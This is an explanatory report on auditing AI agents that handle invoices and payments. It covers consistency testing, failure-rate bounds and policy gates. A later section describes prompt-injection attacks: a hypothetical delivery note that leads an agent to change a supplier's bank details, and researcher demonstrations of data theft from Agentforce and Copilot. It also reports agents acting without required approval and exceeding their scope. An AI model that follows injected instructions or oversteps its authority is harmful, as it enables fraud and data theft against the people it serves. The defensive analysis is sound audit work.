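3. If the supplier number is not in the accounting system, move the email to a folder for a clerk and go back to step 1.
4. Enter the three values on the invoice screen.
5. Press "save", move the email to the "done" folder and go back to step 1.

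An auditor can work out from this what permissions and results to expect before she sees the bot run. The bot needs to read and move email, look up supplier numbers and enter invoices. It never edits a supplier or releases a payment, so permission to do either would be excess access. Each email should end up in one of two folders, and the number in the "done" folder should equal the number of invoices the bot saved. If the log contains a change to a supplier's bank details, she knows something is wrong without having to decide whether the change was a good idea. Somebody altered the script, somebody else used the account, or the software malfunctioned.

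An auditor can compare the approved script with the one on the server. If they match, the bot has the same instructions that someone reviewed. This is largely why auditors sometimes test an automated control once and then rely on it. HUD's evaluators examined the project files for five bots and found required documents or approvals missing from all five. That is a failing, but an auditor could still have read the code to work out what each bot was supposed to do.

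A script states everything the bot is meant to do, but it doesn't explain why the company wanted those actions, and they may have effects that nobody intended. If a supplier redesigns its form and puts the order number where the amount used to be, the bot will follow step 2 exactly and enter an invoice for an enormous amount. *Security by envelopment (2023)*, a study of a bot at the Finnish engineering company Wärtsilä, calls this weakness "mindlessness". The bot follows its rules without any awareness of the context, so it doesn't adjust to small variations as a person doing a routine task would.

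The study's remedy comes from factory robots. A factory marks out the area a robot arm can reach and keeps everything else out of it. The robot needs more possible states than its environment has, and the enclosure keeps the environment simple enough for that. A company does the same for a software bot by restricting which inputs it accepts, which systems it can enter and where it can send output. The invoice company, for example, could require every supplier to use the same form and have the bot reject anything else. At Wärtsilä, researchers and staff spent seven months in 2018 designing a bot that handled sensitive personal data for notifications about employees sent to work in other EU countries. They derived design principles for these boundaries, access rights and audit trails.

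An agent's instructions don't give the auditor the same information as a bot's script. A request to pay all valid invoices doesn't specify which permissions the agent needs or how many supplier records it should have opened. If the agent changed a supplier's bank details, the change might have been part of the job. To find out, the auditor has to look at the evidence the agent had, such as the supplier's letter, and judge whether the change was justified. That takes much longer than comparing a log with a script, and two auditors might disagree.

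Any explanation the agent writes of its actions is not a substitute for a script, because nobody approved it in advance and the agent could explain the same action differently tomorrow. The nearest equivalent to an approved script would be a set of fixed limits on what the agent can do. The invoice company could let the agent read only certain folders, pay only existing suppliers and send no more than $2,000 at a time. An auditor could check those limits much as she checks a bot's code. She would then know which payments the agent cannot make, but she would still have to find out why it chose the ones it did.

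## Can an AI agent be tested once, as auditors test an automated control?

An auditor can test the invoice company's three-way match with a handful of invoices and, if nobody changes the program, rely on the result for years. An agent that decides which invoices to pay needs far more tests, and the results go out of date sooner. The auditor can still test the fixed limits around the agent the same way as the three-way match.

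### Why one test is enough for the three-way match

The match is ordinary program code with a set tolerance for differences between the documents. If it blocks an invoice 5 percent above the order today, it will block the same invoice tomorrow. It also treats chairs and laptops alike, because the code doesn't check what the company bought. The auditor therefore needs only one test for each condition the code distinguishes. The Journal of Accountancy explained in 2001 that this "inherent consistency" of computer processing may let auditors test less.

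In *Develop an Effective SAP Automated Controls Benchmarking Strategy*, Toshkoff and Sacramone describe how to test the match in SAP, a widely used accounting system. The auditor reads the tolerances in the system's settings, then tries one invoice that should pass and one that should not. If the tolerance is 1 percent and the company ordered 100 chairs for $2,000, the system should accept an invoice for $2,010 and block one for $2,030. The auditor would add a test for each of the other conditions, such as a bill for 100 chairs when only 90 arrived.

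Relying on these results in later years is called benchmarking, and the first test is the baseline. The PCAOB standard lets the auditor skip the specific tests the following year if the general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations are effective and she keeps testing them. She must also verify that the match has not changed since the baseline. A reliable report of when the company last compiled each live program can help her do this, because a match program last compiled before the baseline is still the one she tested.

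That report would not show a change to the tolerance, because the system stores the tolerance as data. The standard warns that an automated control may depend on tables and parameters, and gives the example of an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates. So she also has to check that the tolerance is still 1 percent.

Benchmarking works best when the auditor can match the control to a defined program in a stable application. According to the standard, it is especially effective for purchased software whose vendor doesn't let customers modify the code. The standard sets no deadline for a new baseline. Toshkoff and Sacramone say three years is generally considered appropriate, or sooner if settings change significantly. They also advise against benchmarking some controls in high-risk areas such as revenue.

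A control can also stop working because the business changes. In the standard's example, a program assumes that a file contains only positive amounts, and then credits begin to appear. If the match only blocks invoices that exceed the order, it would let through a supplier's $50 credit note that should have been for $500, because a negative amount never exceeds the order.

### Why an agent breaks these conditions

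If the company lets its agent compare the documents and decide whether to pay, the auditor can no longer assume that the same invoice will produce the same decision. Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set it to zero wherever the vendor allowed this and still found that agents succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others.

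They attribute the remaining variation to the hardware and software that run the model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A vendor's server processes requests from many customers in batches, and the size of the batch can affect that order. If two next words have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. An agent could therefore treat the same invoice differently on two days because the vendor's other customers sent more requests on one of them.

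A company could reduce this variation by running its own copy of a model on fixed hardware. But even an agent that always gave the same answer to the same invoice might treat a nearly identical one differently. The auditor can read the match's few conditions in the code. Nobody can write such a list for the agent, so she doesn't know which other invoices a successful test covers.

The vendor can also replace the model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was sending requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A company that asked for the old model would have received the new one without changing anything itself. The compilation date would reveal a replacement of the match, but a customer using a model on someone else's server may have only the model's name to go on, which was unreliable here.

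Documents can change an agent's behaviour too. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on tracing agents' mistakes to their causes, describes a case involving a $45,000 consulting invoice. Company policy required the procurement department to review invoices above $25,000, but the agent was reading an old procedure that did not require review below $50,000. The supplier's record listed procurement review as necessary, and the purchase order listed procurement approval as pending. The agent ignored both because the old procedure didn't include checking them. The amounts matched, so it treated the invoice as satisfying the three-way match.

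An automated control can also use outdated data, as the rate table shows. But the auditor can list the tables that the match reads and check the few values that matter. An agent may act on any sentence in any document it opens, so the equivalent list would include the whole procedures folder and every supplier's email.

### How consistent are current agents?

Researchers usually measure consistency by giving an agent the same task several times. They report how often it succeeds on a single run, how often it succeeds at least once, and how often it succeeds every time. The last figure matters most for payments, because a company can't pay an invoice repeatedly and keep the best result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) argues that published scores are too often based on one run, so a vendor's headline success rate may not measure consistency at all.

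*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 simulated workdays in 60 occupations, with language models playing the colleagues. The work was technically easy, but the agent had to know what it could decide or promise without asking someone. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded on 68.2 percent of tasks in a single run. When each task was run three times, it succeeded at least once on 84.0 percent of tasks but all three times on only 50.0 percent.

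In one task, the agent acted as a television programming director who had to move an advertiser's show. The advertiser's contract, which was in the agent's files, required the sales manager to agree before anyone offered a new slot. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything correctly in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered a slot without approval, and in one of those it later tried to withdraw the offer. An auditor who saw only the successful run would have concluded that the agent respected the approval rule.

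These numbers probably overstate how often agents fail at ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four test models had failed. The failures also depend partly on the task. If every run of every task had the same 68.2 percent chance of success, the agent would have solved about 32 percent of tasks every time and 97 percent at least once. The actual figures are closer together because the agent consistently solved some tasks and failed others.

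Kelly and colleagues found an even stronger pattern of this kind on 544 easy questions, many of them about pictures. They arranged the questions in groups of four near-copies, for instance with different names or a different layout, and asked each question six times. The table gives their estimates:

| Model | Correct on one run | Correct on all four runs of a question | Correct on all four runs of all four near-copies |
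|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |

Repeating a question had little effect on GPT-6.2 Astra's score, but asking slightly different versions of it had a larger one. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its near-copies. When a model failed any question in a group of four near-copies, it usually failed just one. The process that produced the questions kept only those that some earlier model had got wrong, so the failure rates don't carry over to invoices. Still, the pattern suggests that an auditor learns more from testing 300 different invoices than from testing one invoice 300 times.

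A model that solves more tasks isn't always more consistent. On the programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. A company that can check several attempts and choose one might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, while the invoice company would have reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra.

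Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* covers 15 agents that use slightly older models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, and 0.36 if one run differs from the other four. The agents' average scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Even at 0.87, about a fifth of the tasks had a run that differed, assuming no task had more than one. The score measures only consistency, so an agent that pays a duplicate invoice in all five runs also scores 1 on that task.

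The agents also tended to choose similar kinds of actions from run to run, but in a different order. The order can matter a great deal with payments, because checking a supplier's new bank details after sending the money is too late to stop it going to the wrong account.

### Will the agent refuse when it should?

Toshkoff and Sacramone's test of the match includes an invoice that should fail. An agent needs many more such tests, because agents seem to be much worse at stopping than at continuing. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models industrial data-analysis tasks in which some steps were valid only if an earlier check had passed. It compared the models' decisions at the same point in the work when the data passed the check and when it failed. The models were right 92 percent of the time when they should have continued and 19 percent of the time when they should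 have stopped or changed course.

In many of the errors (174), the agent reported the correct result of the check and then ran the analysis that this result ruled out. The invoice company's agent would make the same mistake if it noted the missing receipt and paid the invoice anyway.

The 19 percent figure is strict, because it counts a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent's report didn't use it. Experts who reviewed a sample of reports estimated that in 47 percent of them, the agent acted on invalid evidence when it should have stopped. Telling the agents that they were allowed to stop helped some of them. The top-ranked agent's score on stopping rose from 23 to 79 percent, but its score on continuing fell from 82 to 67 percent. An invoice agent with the same instruction might catch more bad invoices but also hold up more good ones. More reasoning was also only a partial solution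 in Barres and colleagues' tests, where it cut failures to take a required action by 30 percent but failures to hold back by only 10 percent.

Agents also meet situations that the match never does, such as a bank's payment service that fails to confirm whether a payment went through. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how 15 openly available models handled such unclear replies, using 12 tasks that required changing a system. The models completed 70 of 180 attempts when the reply was clear. When it was unclear, they completed 67 of 180 if the change had happened, but only 14 of 180 if it hadn't. In most cases they neither checked successfully nor completed a retry.

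The same study compared two versions of each of 24 tasks, one with the correct information from the start and one in which a piece of information was corrected partway through. The right final answer was the same in both, but with the midway correction, 52 of 360 results changed from success to failure and 20 from failure to success. Each model tried each version only once, so some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. An auditor should still include in the test invoices that a supplier corrects after the agent has begun work.

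### Replacing the single test with a failure rate

Since one success doesn't show that the agent will succeed next time, the auditor has to estimate how often it fails. Suppose she tests n randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors. If the agent's true failure rate is f, the chance of this result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of f that makes this chance 5 percent:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

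A higher failure rate would have produced at least one error more than 95 percent of the time. The table applies the bound to the company's 10,000 invoices a month:

| Invoices tested without an error | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 9,500 |
| 25 | 11.3% | 1,129 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 487 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

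One successful test is enough for one condition of the match, but it leaves almost any error rate possible for the agent. After 25 successes, the agent could still be making 1,129 wrong payments a month. At an average of $2,000 each, these would add up to more than $5 million, the threshold for a material error, in the third month. After 300 successes, the worst case is about $200,000 a month, or $2.4 million a year. The true figure could be much lower, and some wrong payments would be recoverable. But a few large invoices could account for most of the money, so she would probably test those separately.

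One error would prove that the match is broken, but an error by the agent only raises its estimated error rate. With one error in 300 tests, the upper bound on that rate is about 1.6 percent, compared with 1.0 percent with no errors. The company therefore has to decide how many errors it will accept. It should do so before testing, because a manager who has already seen five errors may decide that five is acceptable. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, and testing more where results vary or mistakes have worse consequences. COSO's February 2026 guidance on generative AI proposes tolerance ranges.

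The formula assumes that the tests are independent. If the auditor runs each of 30 invoices ten times, she has 300 results, but the agent may give the same result each time it processes the same invoice. In the worst case, the 300 results count as only 30 independent tests, and the bound is 9.5 percent instead of 1 percent.

An overall error rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 2 percent of invoices are duplicates, forgeries or otherwise wrong. A random sample of 300 will contain about six. If the agent handles all six correctly, the upper bound on its failure rate for bad invoices is still 39 percent. The auditor needs a separate sample of invoices that the agent should refuse. The company may not have 300 real ones, so she might have to invent some, and invented ones could be easier to spot.

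### When the bound stops applying

The bound applies only to invoices like those in the sample. Suppose the auditor tests the agent in March, when all the suppliers are American, and in June the company buys a German business whose invoices show amounts in the European format. The agent may read them all correctly, but the March sample doesn't show that it will. The auditor needs a new sample from the German invoices, much as she needs a new baseline for the match when credit notes appear.

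Deliberate attempts to fool the agent are a worse problem because a fraudster doesn't choose invoices at random. If the agent fails on 1 percent of ordinary invoices, she can try different wordings until one works, then use it on every invoice she sends. The failure rate on her invoices could approach 100 percent while the rate in the company's sample stays at 1 percent. Rabanser and colleagues exclude such attacks from their measurements, so a good score for consistency is not evidence that an agent can resist fraud.

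### Testing again after a change

The company can keep a set of past invoices whose correct treatment it knows, and run the agent on them whenever something changes. KPMG's *agentic ai workflows in financial reporting* (2026) similarly recommends comparing agents' outputs with results known to be correct, tracking changes in the model's behaviour and building in automatic stops. This takes less work than retesting a person, because the agent can process the 300 invoices in a test copy of the accounting system and a program can compare its decisions with the right ones.

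Changes that look minor can affect a model's accuracy. Many models have a setting for reasoning effort, which determines how much text the model writes for itself before it answers. An engineer might lower it to save money. Kelly and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on groups of mathematical and rule-following questions. When they lowered the setting from high to low and kept the questions the same, the share of groups the model answered entirely correctly fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent.

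An upgrade also needs a new test, even if the new model is better overall. Claude Fable 5.2 got every answer right in 73.7 percent of Kelly's groups, compared with 49.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.1. But a model that is better on average may still fail on some kinds of invoice that the old one handled.

The retest has to be large enough to detect a deterioration. If an update raises the failure rate from 0.1 to 1 percent, a test on 25 invoices has a 78 percent chance of showing no errors. With 300 invoices, the chance falls to 5 percent. The company should also replace some of the invoices regularly, because engineers who see the same 300 every time may adjust the prompt until the agent passes those and learn little about how it handles others.

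The company should repeat the test periodically, even if nobody knowingly changes anything. Rabanser and colleagues recommend this because the conditions around an agent change over time. They also want companies to set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a trial into live use. Regular tests might also help the company notice if the vendor replaced the model without telling it.

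### What can the auditor still test once?

The company can put a policy gate between the agent and the bank. The gate is ordinary code outside the model that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules. It might allow a payment only if it goes to an existing supplier, is no more than $10,000 and matches an unpaid invoice. The agent can request anything, but only these rules determine whether the gate allows it.

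The auditor can test the gate much as she tests the match. She requests a payment of $10,000, which should go through, and one of $10,001, which should not. She also tries a known and an unknown supplier, and a new and an already paid invoice. If the rules, the data they use and the general controls remain sound, she can benchmark the result. A total spending limit needs a few more tests. If the limit is $100,000 a day and the agent has already spent $95,000, two simultaneous requests for $4,000 each should not both succeed.

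The auditor can also test that the agent's account lacks a particular permission. If the account shouldn't be able to edit supplier records, she logs in with its credentials in a test system, tries to change a bank account number and confirms that the system blocks the change. The result doesn't depend on the model, so she doesn't need to repeat the test when the model changes. She still has to check that nobody has since given the account that permission and that the agent has no other way to edit the records.

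She should send these requests directly to the gate rather than ask the agent to make them. If she tells the agent to pay an unknown supplier, it may decline, and then the request never reaches the gate and she doesn't learn whether the gate works.

The gate also needs reliable information. If it allows a payment when a field reads "goods received: yes", and the agent fills in that field, the code will apply the rule the same way every time, but the result will depend on the agent's judgment. Similarly, in Peng and colleagues' test environment, a program released some data after the agent declared that a check had passed, without comparing the declaration with the true result. The invoice company's gate should read the warehouse's own record, which the agent can't edit.

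A gate can't detect when the agent chooses the wrong invoice within the limits, and attackers can look for harmful payments that the gate's rules allow. But a gate can greatly reduce the sampling an auditor needs to do. Suppose the agent wrongly approves 1 percent of 10,000 invoices a month, and the company keeps the old three-way match as a second check. If the match stops nine out of ten of those payments, about 10 get through each month instead of 100. Showing that the agent alone has an error rate that low, 0.1 percent, would take about 3,000 tests without an error. The match won't help with rent or legal bills that have no purchase order, so the auditor should concentrate her sample there.

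### Don't people vary too?

Management could object that the five employees weren't as consistent as a computer program either. A clerk may query an invoice on Monday and approve an identical one on Friday. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12* already tells auditors who plan to rely on a manual control to test whether people apply it consistently.

The objection's arithmetic is correct. If an auditor examines 25 of a manager's approvals and finds no errors, the upper bound on the manager's failure rate is 11.3 percent, the same as for an agent. It would be unfair to require perfection of the agent when the company never required it of the manager. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people answered 90.8 percent of the easy questions correctly, a lower share than either model in the table above. Barres and colleagues had professionals do some of the same simulated workdays as the agents. The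 average agent's pass rate on the technical checks was 26 percentage points higher than the professionals', but it did about as well as they did on discretion and fairness. The professionals were at a disadvantage because the company was new to them and their clock ran eight times faster than real time.

But the auditor considers a manager's competence as well as the sample, and can reasonably assume that someone who handles a complicated contract correctly can also read the total on a simple bill. This assumption is unsafe for an agent. Kelly and colleagues found that the kinds of question people had most trouble with tended to be the ones models answered most accurately, and the reverse. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were easy for people but among the tasks models did worst on. An agent that handles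 difficult contracts correctly may therefore still misread a scanned receipt.

A sample of a person's work also covers a longer period than a sample of an agent's. If the same manager approves invoices all year, 25 approvals spread over the year are all evidence about the same person. If engineers change the agent every week, it goes through 52 versions in a year, and a sample of 25 leaves at least 27 versions untested. The PCAOB standard already treats a change in key personnel as a reason to reconsider a control's risk. Changing the model is rather like replacing the manager, although the agent keeps the same name and login.

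If one of a company's five human approvers misunderstands a new tax rule, the others may get it right and somebody may notice the difference. Five agents that use the same model and prompt are likely to share the misunderstanding, and an update could introduce it to all of them overnight. A fraudster can also get a copy of a public model and test fake invoices on it in private until it approves one, whereas a human manager might report her for trying the same thing.

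A company can test an agent more extensively than it can test a manager. It can give the agent 3,000 old invoices over a weekend and repeat the test after every change, while a manager would get tired, remember some of the invoices and take more care because he knew it was a test. An auditor who tests the agent on only 25 invoices because that was enough for the manager gives up this advantage.

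## What happens to access controls when an agent follows instructions in the material it reads?

Access reviewers assume that a properly authorized account acts for its owner. Once a clerk is approved to enter invoices, the company treats whatever her login enters as her work. She may be careless or dishonest, but a supplier can't take control of her login by sending her a letter. The assumption may fail for an AI agent that follows instructions in the material it reads. The agent's account can have the right owner, the right permissions and a securely stored key, and still carry out the wishes of someone who has no account.

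### The confused deputy

Ordinary programs had a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code into runnable form, at a company that sold time on its computers. The company let the compiler write files in the compiler's home directory to record usage statistics, but the customers' billing file was there too. Users could choose the file where the compiler saved debugging notes, and one user chose the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

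The compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and it had no way to indicate which one it was using. The company first added a command for switching between them, but some programs needed more than two sources. The last version of the rules for opening a file that Hardy wrote down contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Hardy preferred "capabilities", tokens that both identify a file and grant access to it. A user who wants debugging notes gives the compiler a capability for the file where they should go. A user without access to the billing file has no capability for it, so the compiler can't write notes there on his behalf.

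The invoice company's agent also works for one party while taking input from another, but its problem is harder to fix. The compiler never treated a file name as part of its program, whereas a language model receives the finance manager's request, the company's procedures and the supplier's letter as one sequence of text. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models can't reliably weigh instructions by where they came from.

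Willison coined the term "prompt injection" for attacks that exploit an agent's tendency to follow instructions in the material it reads. He distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users try to get a model to break its vendor's rules, for instance by giving out dangerous recipes. A company that trusts its own staff may not worry much about jailbreaking, but prompt injection can come from anyone whose text the agent reads, and the victim is usually the company or person the agent works for.

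### A payment that passes every review

Suppose the invoice company has divided the work according to its conflict matrix. The agent maintains supplier records and records receipts, one employee raises orders and enters invoices, and another releases payments. The agent reads a mailbox where suppliers send delivery notes and notices that they have changed banks.

Suppose the finance manager asks the agent to deal with the day's supplier mail, which includes an email that appears to come from a timber supplier. The attached delivery note is accurate, but it also contains text that leads the agent to replace the supplier's bank details. Two days later, the employee who releases payments sees that the order, receipt and invoice agree, and pays the invoice into a stranger's account. If the supplier sends 40 invoices a month at the company's average of $2,000, the company loses $80,000 a month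 until the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid.

An auditor reviewing privileged access would find nothing wrong with the agent's account. It has a named owner, and an approved request covers changes to bank details. The agent makes about 40 such changes a month, so its usage record also supports the permission. Checking delegated authority wouldn't reveal a problem either, because the finance manager has this permission and did delegate it. An alert for payments made within an hour of a bank change would miss a payment made two days later.

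Narrower access would have stopped the attack if the manager had asked the agent only to record deliveries, since that task doesn't require editing bank details. But the manager asked it to deal with all the supplier mail, so it needed permission to edit them.

A reviewer recertifying the agent's access would also approve the permission, because the agent still needs it. The company's daily fingerprint of the agent's setup hasn't changed, because it covers the model, prompt and tools but not the letters the agent reads.

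The conflict matrix shows no forbidden pair, and the outsider didn't need an inside accomplice. The employee who released the payment served as a second control, but she checked the invoice and relied on the supplier record for the account number.

Forged letters fool clerks too, and a company that accepts new bank details by letter has a weak control whether a clerk or an agent reads it. But a forged letter normally gives a clerk false information about the job she is already doing. A clerk recording a delivery would find it very odd if the delivery note included an instruction to change a bank account. Injected text can lead an agent to take on a new job, so the company has to consider everything the agent's account can do, not only the current task.

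An auditor can find this exposure by extending the earlier check of everything a party can cause. She adds a party with no account, "anyone who can email the supplier mailbox", and draws an arrow from it to the agent. R(p), the set of duties this outsider can cause, now contains maintaining suppliers and recording receipts. The matrix allows an employee to hold both duties, but an outsider shouldn't be able to cause either one unless somebody inside the company agrees. For outsiders, R(p) should therefore be empty, which is a stricter test than the matrix.

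### Demonstrations in products that companies use

Salesforce's customer-management software includes an agent, Agentforce, that can answer employees' questions about sales leads. Anyone can become a lead by filling in a form on a company's website. In September 2025, Willison described how the researcher Sasi Levi and the firm Noma Security put instructions in such a form. When an employee later asked the agent about that lead, it sent data about the company's leads to a server the researchers controlled.

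Salesforce restricted which outside sites its pages could load images from, which should have prevented this. But the list of trusted sites still included one whose registration had expired, and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. A review of the agent's permissions would probably have missed the weakness, because the list wasn't part of those permissions.

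Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without asking for approval. In May 2026, Willison reported that opening such a message could send data to an outside site, including links that would let an attacker download the user's files. An auditor who saw "may email own user" in a list of permissions would reasonably have classed it as internal.

These were demonstrations by researchers, so they establish that the attacks worked but not how often criminals use them.

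### How often do attacks succeed against current models?

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on realistic office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio, with attacks hidden in the material. The attacks try to steal data, install ransomware or change systems without authorization. The results include models released in the autumn of 2026:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Margin of error (percentage points) |
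|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, and it designed the attacks to succeed where older tests no longer did. The differences between models are still informative. The invoice company's choice of model could matter a great deal, and a newer model can be more vulnerable than the one it replaces. Considerably more attacks succeeded against Kimi K3.1 Pro than against the older Kimi K3.

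Even the lowest rate gives limited protection against someone who can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each email has a 2.4 percent chance of succeeding, 30 emails give the attacker a 52 percent chance of at least one success, and at 10 percent per email that rises to 96 percent. These figures assume independent attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one message will probably resist a close copy. But the attacker can also learn from her failures, and emails cost almost nothing to send.

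Vendors' own figures can look much better. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's results for a different GPT-6 model. It scored 99.99 percent against direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13 percent against indirect ones, where the instructions are in outside content. An auditor reading a vendor's security documents needs the second figure, because text from suppliers reaches the agent as outside content.

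Anthropic commissioned a firm called Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code, its programming agent. In August 2026, Willison reported that none of 720 attacks had succeeded against three Claude models. The agent was running in "auto mode", in which an automatic check replaces most requests for a person's approval. If all 720 attempts were independent, the formula for error-free tests puts the 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate at 0.4 percent. But the test used only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If repeated runs of a scenario add no information, the bound is 4.1 percent.

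The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed his own attack, which succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time. Heaton (2026) notes in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that this was a small sample. Even so, the success rate far exceeds either bound. The results are compatible because the bounds cover attacks like the 72 in the test, and Rehberger was free to look for a different kind.

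Some benchmarks also test a model less severely than a determined attacker would. Anthropic's September 2026 safety report on Claude Fable 5.1 describes a test built from 1,804 attacks submitted to public competitions. The attacks cover 37 scenarios, and their aims include unintended financial transactions. Models that were targets in those competitions usually do worse on the test because people tailored their attacks to them, so Anthropic reports results only for models that weren't targets, to make the comparison fair. That is reasonable, but a fraudster who wants to rob the invoice company can tailor her attack to whichever model it uses.

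An auditor therefore shouldn't count a model's resistance to prompt injection as a control that prevents unauthorized payments. Resistance reduces the number of successful attacks, but the company still needs to limit what a successful attack can do.

### Rules about dangerous combinations

Willison and Meta have proposed rules for agents that resemble a conflict matrix but also take into account what an agent reads.

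Willison's "lethal trifecta" is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal the data. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, collect confidential information and send it to the attacker. He advises people who connect their own tools to an agent to avoid the combination.

This rule is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover the timber payment. If the company's agent couldn't send anything outside the company, it would no longer have the trifecta, but it could still read email and replace a bank account number in the accounts.

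Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something that persists, such as a supplier record. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have at most two of the three properties in a session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't act autonomously, but should have a person's approval or another reliable form of validation. The rule has the same form as the constraint on conflicting roles, with three properties in the set and n = 3.

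The company could choose among three designs:

| Properties | What the agent could do unattended | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Read supplier mail and the accounts, and draft changes for a person to approve | The person approves a bad change without checking it |
| A and C | Read supplier mail and answer general questions, without access to the accounts | The agent sends misleading answers in the company's name |
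| B and C | Update the accounts from information that employees have verified | The agent makes a mistake, or the verified information is wrong |

*Agents Rule of Two* (Conffab, 2025) describes Meta's diagram as labeling each pair of properties "Safe". That label is too strong, as the last column shows. Meta is more careful in its own text, where it warns that a user may approve a request blindly and that the rule doesn't replace least privilege.

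The rule is stricter than it first appears, because one permission can give an agent two properties. Editing a supplier record involves a sensitive system and changes state, so an agent with that permission can't also read supplier mail. The same is true of entering invoices. Read literally, the rule forbids an agent from copying emailed invoices into the accounting system unattended, a job many simple bots already do.

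The exception for reliable validation makes this more practical. After the agent enters an invoice, the three-way match and the employee who releases payments both check it. Nobody routinely checks a new bank account number. The company could therefore let the agent enter invoices that have an order and a receipt, and require approval for the 40 changes of bank details each month. The company would be judging for itself that the later checks are good enough, so an auditor should test them before accepting that judgment.

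Agents can each satisfy the rule and still pass an attack along. Suppose one agent reads supplier mail and saves summaries in a shared folder, but has no access to the accounts. A second agent treats the folder as internal and updates supplier records from it. The first has properties A and C, and the second appears to have only B and C. But the supplier's text can reach the second agent through a summary, so the second agent has all three. Meta's example of an internal coding agent deals with this by filtering data by author. To use the same filter, the invoice company would have to keep track of the original author whenever one agent passed information to another.

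The rule also doesn't cover agents that cause harm without any outside instruction. O'Flaherty (2026) reports in *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research. She presents this as one of several cases of agents exceeding their intended scope, not as a prompt injection. Keeping untrusted text away from an agent wouldn't prevent that kind of failure.

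### Enforcing the rules with a policy gate

Telling the agent in its prompt to ignore instructions from suppliers may help, but it leaves the decision to the model, which the supplier's text can still influence. A policy gate runs outside the model, so the text can't change the rules it applies.

For bank details, the invoice company's gate could work like this:

1. The agent asks to change supplier 2208's account number.
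2. The gate looks for a confirmation in a table that employees can edit and the agent can't.
3. If the table contains the same supplier and the same new number, the gate makes the change.
4. Otherwise it leaves the old number in place and asks an employee to phone the supplier.

The employee has to call a number the company already had, because the number in the letter may be the attacker's. If each call takes ten minutes, checking 40 changes a month takes less than seven hours. The agent can still record deliveries without waiting for anyone.

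This gate would have stopped the timber fraud however the attacker worded the delivery note, but it protects only bank details. If the note led the agent to record timber that never arrived, the gate would not stop it, and the false receipt would pass the three-way match. The company would need a second rule, such as allowing the agent to record a delivery only if the warehouse has scanned it.

Researchers have built more general systems. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that outside checks cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 98.3 to 7.7 percent, but also refused 11.1 percent of legitimate tasks. The paper also describes three earlier systems that put the check in different places.

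Progent applies fixed least-privilege rules to each tool call, which is an agent's request for a program to do something. The invoice company's $10,000 payment limit could be one of these rules. An auditor can read them, but somebody has to write one for every tool that could do damage.

CaMeL uses two language models. One receives only trusted instructions and the other handles untrusted data. A separate program uses capabilities like Hardy's to enforce rules about what the agent may do with that data. The first model might plan to read the delivery note, find the order and record the quantity. The second would extract the quantity from the note. Text in the note couldn't add a bank change to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never receives that text. The quantity could still be false. The design suits predictable work better than a request like "deal with the supplier mail",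 where the steps depend on what the messages contain.

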